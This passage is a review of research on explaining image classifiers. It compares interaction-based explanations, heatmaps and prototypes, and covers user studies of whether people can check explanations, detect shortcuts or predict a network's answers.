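Once people have marked the right regions, a network can be trained until its explanations match the marks. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training also changes what the network relies on. They pasted items of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a background that tended to match the class, or a colour cast over the whole image. They measured accuracy on images where the shortcut was random and no longer helped.

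Two of their training methods constrain the explanation. One penalises importance outside the clothing, and the other pushes the importance map to match the clothing's outline. Another method uses the same outline to add training images that show the clothing without its background. The table gives the largest average gains for each approach, in percentage points.

| Training method | Main benefit | Accuracy without the shortcut |
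|---|---|---|
| Correct the explanation | Importance on the object: up to +14 | At most +1.6 |
| Change the training data | More reliance on the object | Up to +4.8 |

Correcting the explanation made the maps look much better but improved the network's behaviour only slightly. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise it directly. Their accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because they chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same kind of shortcut-free test. Changing the data worked less well for the colour cast, which cannot be cut away because it covers the clothing as well as the background.

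Explanations did not reliably become more faithful when a network became more accurate or relied more on the object being classified. When 95% of the training backgrounds matched the class, showing a ResNet-18 the clothing alone made it more accurate and more reliant on the clothing. But all six explanation methods tested became less faithful to that network, in that their maps predicted the effect of altering parts of the image less well.

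The study's training corrected importance maps based on gradients, and maps of that kind improved the most. Maps based on hiding parts of the image improved less, and less consistently. Interaction lists also come from hiding regions, so it may be harder to make them look sensible without changing the network's behaviour. Nobody has yet trained a network to produce object-only lists and then checked whether it stops using the background.

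## Can people check what the interactions say?

A person can check that the dog's body and the grass have a joint effect of 0.8 by running the classifier four times, with both regions shown, each one alone, and neither, and calculating 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. Checking a joint effect of k regions takes 2ᵏ runs, so six regions take 64. If painting over the hidden regions takes ten seconds per image, checking the pair takes 40 seconds and checking the group of six takes almost eleven minutes. An explanation may have dozens of salient interactions. Many of them can be checked with some of the same images, but checking every interaction among ten regions takes 1,024 images, or nearly three hours of painting.

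Errors in the scores also add up. If uneven painting changes each score by about 0.05 at random, the typical error is 0.1 for a pair of regions and 0.4 for a group of six. An apparent effect of 0.4 for a group of six could therefore come entirely from uneven painting.

The person also has to use the same baseline value as the experimenter and leave the same parts of the image visible. OR effects can also make a correct list look wrong. The second list for the dog photograph gives 1.0 for "body and grass", but a person who combines the scores from the four runs would get 0.8, because the calculation subtracts the 0.2 for "body or grass". They would then wrongly reject the list. It is safer to predict a score from the whole list and compare it with the network's score. With the body and grass visible, the prediction from the second list is 0.3 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.5, which matches the network's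 score.

Even a perfect check confirms only the value of the interaction, not whether the network responded to the shape, colour or texture of the dog's body. To find out, the person has to alter these properties and measure the joint effect again. Each altered body needs two new runs, one with the grass and one without, because the other two images don't show the body. Testing every combination of alterations takes 14 runs on top of the original four. Someone also has to produce images in which the colour changes but the shape doesn't, which is harder than covering a region with a grey patch.

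### Tools for painting and editing

*Interaction as Explanation* (Yun, 2024) presents a web page where a user paints over parts of a photograph, or erases the paint, and then has a ResNet-50 classify what is left. The "interaction" in the title is between the user and the tool. Yun tried it on five photographs, making two masked versions of each.

| Photograph | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
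| Golden retriever | Dog only: "golden retriever", 49% | Face only: "Labrador retriever", 83% |
| Soccer ball | Ball only: "soccer ball", 94% | Ball and a leg: "soccer ball", 86% |
| Coffee mug | Mug only: "coffee mug", 74% | Mug without its handle: "pill bottle", 44% |
| Bakery | Shelves only: "tobacco shop", 8% | Shelves, a person and some of the interior: "bakery", 46% |
| Cinema | Screen and stage: "spotlight", 14% | Screen, stage and some seats: "cinema", 32% |

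Two versions are not enough to measure a joint effect, although the last two rows look like examples of one. Nobody tested the cinema seats without the screen, and the seats alone might have been enough. The tool also reports only the class with the highest probability. When the answer changes to "Labrador retriever" at 83%, the user can tell that "golden retriever" is at 17% or less, but the formula requires its exact score. A tool for checking interactions would have to show the same class's score for every version.

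Yun chose what to paint and did no user study, so the demonstration shows that the tool runs but not whether it helps anyone understand the network.

Other tools change the content of a region instead of hiding it. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) used an image generator to mix features from several faces, so a user could vary skin tone, makeup or expression and watch the classifier's score. In one example, importance maps for a network that detects smiles highlighted almost only the area around the mouth. But darker skin and hair turned an uncertain answer into a confident "not smiling", and more makeup moved the score towards "smiling", although the mouth stayed nearly the same. In other photographs, closing an open mouth hardly lowered the score.

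A list of interactions between facial parts could have the same gap, because it names the parts but not their colours. Editing also has weaknesses. Kirchler and colleagues admit they could not always separate skin tone from lighting, and their evidence consists of case studies. The user also has to think of skin tone before testing it.

### The closest test with people

Zhang's group has tested AND and OR effects by computation, for example by measuring how well they fit the network's scores and whether they recur in a second network. People mark regions or phrases in some of these studies, but they don't judge the effects in any of them. The closest evidence comes from the structured attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues, which show sets of patches that are sufficient for the network's classification and how its confidence changes as patches are removed.

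Sixty engineering students, randomly divided into three groups, each answered ten questions. Each question showed an ImageNet photograph and two partly covered versions of it, and the student had to choose the version that the network would more confidently assign to the original class. Students answered first without an explanation and then with one, either a graph or a heatmap made by Grad-CAM or I-GOS.

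Students with graphs got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for those with I-GOS heatmaps and 5.3 for those with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Guessing would average 5. The graphs' advantage over the heatmaps is about two standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later overview of the work, reports 57% accuracy without any explanation, which is slightly but not significantly higher than with the heatmaps.

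Students with graphs were also more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident either way. The graphs took longer to read. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores fell when Shitole and colleagues removed either the branches below the sufficient sets or a feature that highlighted the parts of the graph related to each answer. Students using the version without highlighting still scored higher than those using either heatmap.

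The task suited the graphs because they show the network's confidence for many covered versions of the photograph. A student could often look for a similar version and compare the numbers. The study therefore shows that people can use these numbers, but not that they understand the network.

A person could make the same predictions from a list of AND and OR effects by adding them up. For the dog photograph, the list gives 2.5 for the head and body and 1.5 for the body and grass, so the first pair scores higher. This is easy with five effects, but with forty the person has to find every effect whose condition holds and add them all without missing a negative one. Shitole and colleagues did not test anything that demanding.

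### Predicting the network's answer

A harder test takes the explanation away before people make their predictions. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, collected data from 1,150 people online. Participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, and most groups also saw a heatmap for each. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. They did this three times, with new examples each time.

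Three experiments each had about 240 people after screening, with about 30 per group. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. In the second, the network separated two families of leaves that people could not tell apart by shape. In the third, the network confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had misclassified half the photographs shown. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds.

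| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap | Heatmap types that helped significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62% | 82% | 3 of 6 |
| Leaf family | 75% | 85% | 3 of 6 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 60% | 60% | 0 of 6 |

The type of explanation accounted for about 9% of the variation between participants in the first experiment and 4% in the second. Grad-CAM was the best method for the wolves but was not among the three that helped with the leaves. More faithful heatmaps were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful.

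Colin, Fel and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. The regions the heatmaps marked looked much the same in both species. A person who learns that the network uses the ears still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters.

Interactions also show which regions act together, but a list with an effect for "ears and snout" leaves the same question unanswered. Such a list probably wouldn't help much with the foxes. It might help with a network that uses snow only when fur is also visible, because the missing information there is that the network uses the two together.

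### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use explanations to spot a classifier's mistakes. Nearly 1,000 people took part in studies of four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to small patches from training photographs, called prototypes.

When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another test, they saw four predictions with explanations and had to choose the correct one. The class names were hidden so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They chose correctly only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even so, they would give up the explanations only for a network that was 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

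*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of Kim and colleagues' study. It argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable, that parts of an explanation may make no sense on their own, and that the researchers hid the activation values that prototype networks use to make predictions. These objections apply more to the prototype methods than to the heatmaps, and they don't explain why people found wrong predictions convincing.

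People also could not rate each interaction separately in a study, because an effect of −1 for a pair can mean either that the two regions carry the same information, as two wheels might, or that one region cancels the other.

### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

A person who checks a network before a hospital or company uses it often doesn't know what might be wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this situation by training networks to rely on a known shortcut (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background). To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that lacked it. They counted the network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of its answers switched to the associated class, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

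Two hundred people then rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Participants saw either the predictions alone or one of three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the image
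- TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines
- a ranking of the training images that most influenced the answer

None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the shortcut. Among people who knew what to look for, only TCAV helped, and only when the cue was visible. The blurred background was hard to detect even in computational tests. Those tests also produced false alarms, in which heatmaps pointed to a shortcut that the network did not use.

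An interaction list could fail to reveal that a classifier relies on an agency logo to recognize horses. If someone inspects only horse photographs without the logo, the lists for those photographs can't include its effect. If the logo is on the horse's flank, the list might show an effect for "head and flank", which sounds like a good reason to call an animal a horse. A person would notice the logo only by looking closely at the flank.

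*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting a shortcut even when it is unknown. It bases this on comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. But a program can find differences that people overlook, and someone who inspects a single network usually has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

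### Studies from 2025 and 2026

The experiments with heatmaps and prototypes are several years old. Later studies have tried better displays, newer networks and different formats, but some of the same difficulties remain.

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing how people would check interactions by hand. In the study, 24 people with varied experience of birds and machine learning tried mock-up explanations for a bird classifier. Each person tried twelve displays, covering three kinds of explanation in four formats. One format let them edit the bird with six menus, each offering two versions of a part, such as a red or a blue wing. The menus allow 2⁶ = 64 different images, the number needed to check an effect of order six.

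In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one part at a time and restored it before trying the next. In those trials they saw at most seven of the 64 images, and none with two parts changed. Eleven people had trouble working out what caused what, and one said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences". Twelve found the editing overwhelming.

In the dog example, a person who hides one region at a time sees the score of 3.5 fall by 2.0 without the head, 2.3 without the body and 1.0 without the grass. These drops add up to 5.3, which is 1.8 more than the score, because this method counts the two pair effects twice. An attentive person could work out from the excess that some regions act together, but not which ones, which is the information the list provides.

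Participants rated the editing format as more informative than the others, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between formats. These ratings don't measure how well participants actually understood it. Editing helped six people correct a misunderstanding of the original explanation, and with only 24 participants, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

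Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied how people interpret the features inside modern networks. They used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's activations into thousands of simpler features. Each participant saw images that strongly activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it responds. They then either clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. The analysis covers 377 people and about 13,400 responses.

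Two of the six networks were vision transformers trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models, general-purpose networks that others adapt to particular tasks. On a location scale where 50 is chance, the larger of the labelled-image networks scored 86 and the foundation models scored between 71 and 80. People also agreed less about what the foundation models' features represent. A network's performance on other tasks did not predict how well people understood it.

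Participants' confidence was unreliable. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, one of the foundation models, although it scored lowest on location and agreement. Someone who reads "body and grass" on a list has a similar task. They have to guess what the network responds to in each region, and they may feel sure of a wrong guess.

The same paper includes a control experiment for an older test, in which participants saw example images for a feature and chose which of two new images also activated it. When Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues replaced the best examples with nearly uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60% of the time for one network and 54% for another. They could rule out an answer without understanding the feature. A test of interaction lists would also need a similar control group, because the accuracy expected from guessing would be too low a standard.

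In a third study, *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) tried to make explanations quicker to read by turning them into line drawings that keep the strokes most relevant to the predicted class. They interviewed 19 people about drawings of faces and 10 about drawings of skin lesions. In a timed experiment, 176 people saw a face for a fraction of a second, as a photograph, a heatmap, a sketch or another drawing, and then named its expression.

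With 33 milliseconds of viewing time, people who saw sketches matched the network's answer more often than people who saw photographs. With longer viewing times, people who saw photographs matched it most often. People who saw heatmaps matched it least often, but in this condition the heatmaps appeared without the photograph underneath, which makes them almost impossible to read. In the interviews about skin lesions, people said that sketches drew attention to irregular borders but also took more effort.

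Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether people notice the network's mistakes. This is a serious gap, because the method adjusts the drawing of a face to fit the expression the network predicts. If the network misclassified a disgusted face as happy, the sketch would probably look happier than the face, and people who understood the sketch quickly would agree with the wrong answer sooner.

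### Does an interaction make the answer cheaper to verify?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that many explanations fail to help partly because an explanation improves a person's decision only if it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. Their standard is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either alone.

The main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but anyone can follow the drawn one and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the AI's answer but not refute it, since a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out.

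Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the human-AI team did not outperform both of its members. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the team outperformed both. None of the three results on image classification is among these five. The remaining three of the 29 are unclear, because people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allow verification after the results were known, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

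Interactions do little to help people check whether a classifier is right about an ordinary photograph. Anyone can see whether it shows a dog without knowing that the interaction between the body and the grass has an effect of 0.8. For a difficult scan, the list of interactions would show which regions raised the score for "tumour", but not whether there is a tumour.

An explanation can still expose a bad reason, such as relying on a mark outside the lung in a lung scan. Fok and Weld argue that this rarely improves decisions, because the AI may be wrong for a reason that looks sensible or right for one that doesn't. For example, a network that relies on the lawn may still be right that the animal is a dog. A person who rejects the reason also still has to classify the photograph themselves.

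The result is different if people are checking a claim about the network. Finding the effect for body and grass with the full method takes 1,024 runs, but confirming it takes four. As with the maze, checking the answer takes much less work than finding it. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to single decisions, but they suggest explanations may be better suited to auditing and debugging a model.

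Here too, confirming every effect on a list doesn't show that the list is complete. A person can look for missing effects by choosing masked states at random and comparing the predicted scores with the real ones. Omitting an AND effect between two regions changes the predicted score for a quarter of all masked states, so ten random states include at least one of these 94% of the time. Omitting an effect of order six changes the score for only one state in 64, so ten random states would include one 15% of the time, and it would take about 183 states to reach 94%.

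### What gets in the way

Judging by the study by Adebayo and colleagues, people need more than knowledge of machine learning to check an explanation. Whether participants knew which shortcut to look for mattered more, and even when they knew, most explanations did not help. Fok and Weld point out that checking also takes knowledge of the task. In their example, two people use an AI that is right 10% of the time, and its explanations let both recognise every correct answer. The person who is right 80% of the time alone reaches 82%, and the one who is right 50% of the time alone reaches 55%, so perfect checking narrows the gap between them only from 30 percentage points to 27.

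The number of items is a more practical problem. Shitole and colleagues based each graph on at most three sufficient sets and did not expand branches where the network's confidence was below 40%. Kim and colleagues found in pilot studies that ProtoTree, with up to ten decisions per image, overwhelmed people, so they asked participants to make only the last two. Both teams had to shorten their explanations before testing them, and a list of forty interactions would need shortening too. A test of the shortened list would provide little evidence about the full one.

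People also tend to accept explanations that match their expectations. Examples include the convincing explanations for wrong answers and the smile detector, where a heatmap highlighted the mouth, as anyone would expect, and hid the effect of skin tone. Fok and Weld add that when an explanation contradicts a person's expectations, the person may explain the difference away.

Most people expect the object in an image to matter. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller and colleagues review an experiment in which people ranked segments of complex scenes by their relevance for classification and put the main object first. Other people then needed fewer segments to recognise a scene when they saw the segments in a network's order, which included more of the surroundings, than when they saw them in the human order. So the first group had underrated context that helps people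 recognise scenes.

A reviewer with this habit would probably approve an interaction between the horse's head and flank, and object to one between the duck and the water. Both judgments can be wrong for new photographs, as with the logo on the flank. Better-looking explanations would make this problem worse, since Dembinsky and colleagues were able to move importance onto the object with little change in what the network relied on.

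Müller and colleagues ran experiments in which people saw only the parts of an image that an importance map had selected. Parts chosen by Grad-CAM were easy to classify for indoor scenes and landscapes but not for objects. XRAI, a method that selects whole regions, gave the opposite result. A successful test of interaction lists on birds or faces would therefore not show whether the lists also work for kitchens or beaches.

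### Making the check easier

One remedy is to use fewer regions and name them. "Body and grass: +0.8" is easier to read than "patches 14 and 22: +0.8". In the study by Panigrahi and colleagues, a format that named the bird part under the cursor made it significantly easier to connect the image with its meaning, and people preferred it to the static and editing formats. Twelve participants said a slider for hiding less important items made explanations less overwhelming.

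Names and sliders have drawbacks. Merging the head and body into "dog" changes the interactions, and a slider set to 0.9 would remove the only joint effect between the dog and the lawn. It would be safer to sort the list first and always show the largest mixed and background-only effects, even when many object-only effects are larger.

Researchers could also test understanding by asking people to predict a classifier's scores, rather than asking whether an explanation seems clear. The two classifiers with identical importance maps would make a good test, because only someone who understands the lists should be able to predict how the classifiers' scores for the head and grass differ. The study would need a group that sees no explanation, as in the experiments by Colin, Fel and colleagues, and researchers should remove the lists before asking about new photographs.

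A program can do most of the arithmetic. It can repeat the four runs with several baseline values, discard effects that change sign, and count how often the rest recur. For 1,000 photographs with 40 salient interactions each, a reviewer would otherwise have to check 40,000 effects. If the parts have names, the program can group the effects into a much shorter list, with entries such as "dog's body and grass, in 310 photographs" and a few examples of each.

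Such screening can miss a rare shortcut or pass on a false alarm. A reviewer who suspects the logo can test it without studying more explanations, by pasting it onto 100 photographs of other animals and counting how many the network now classifies as horses. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to confirm their shortcuts.
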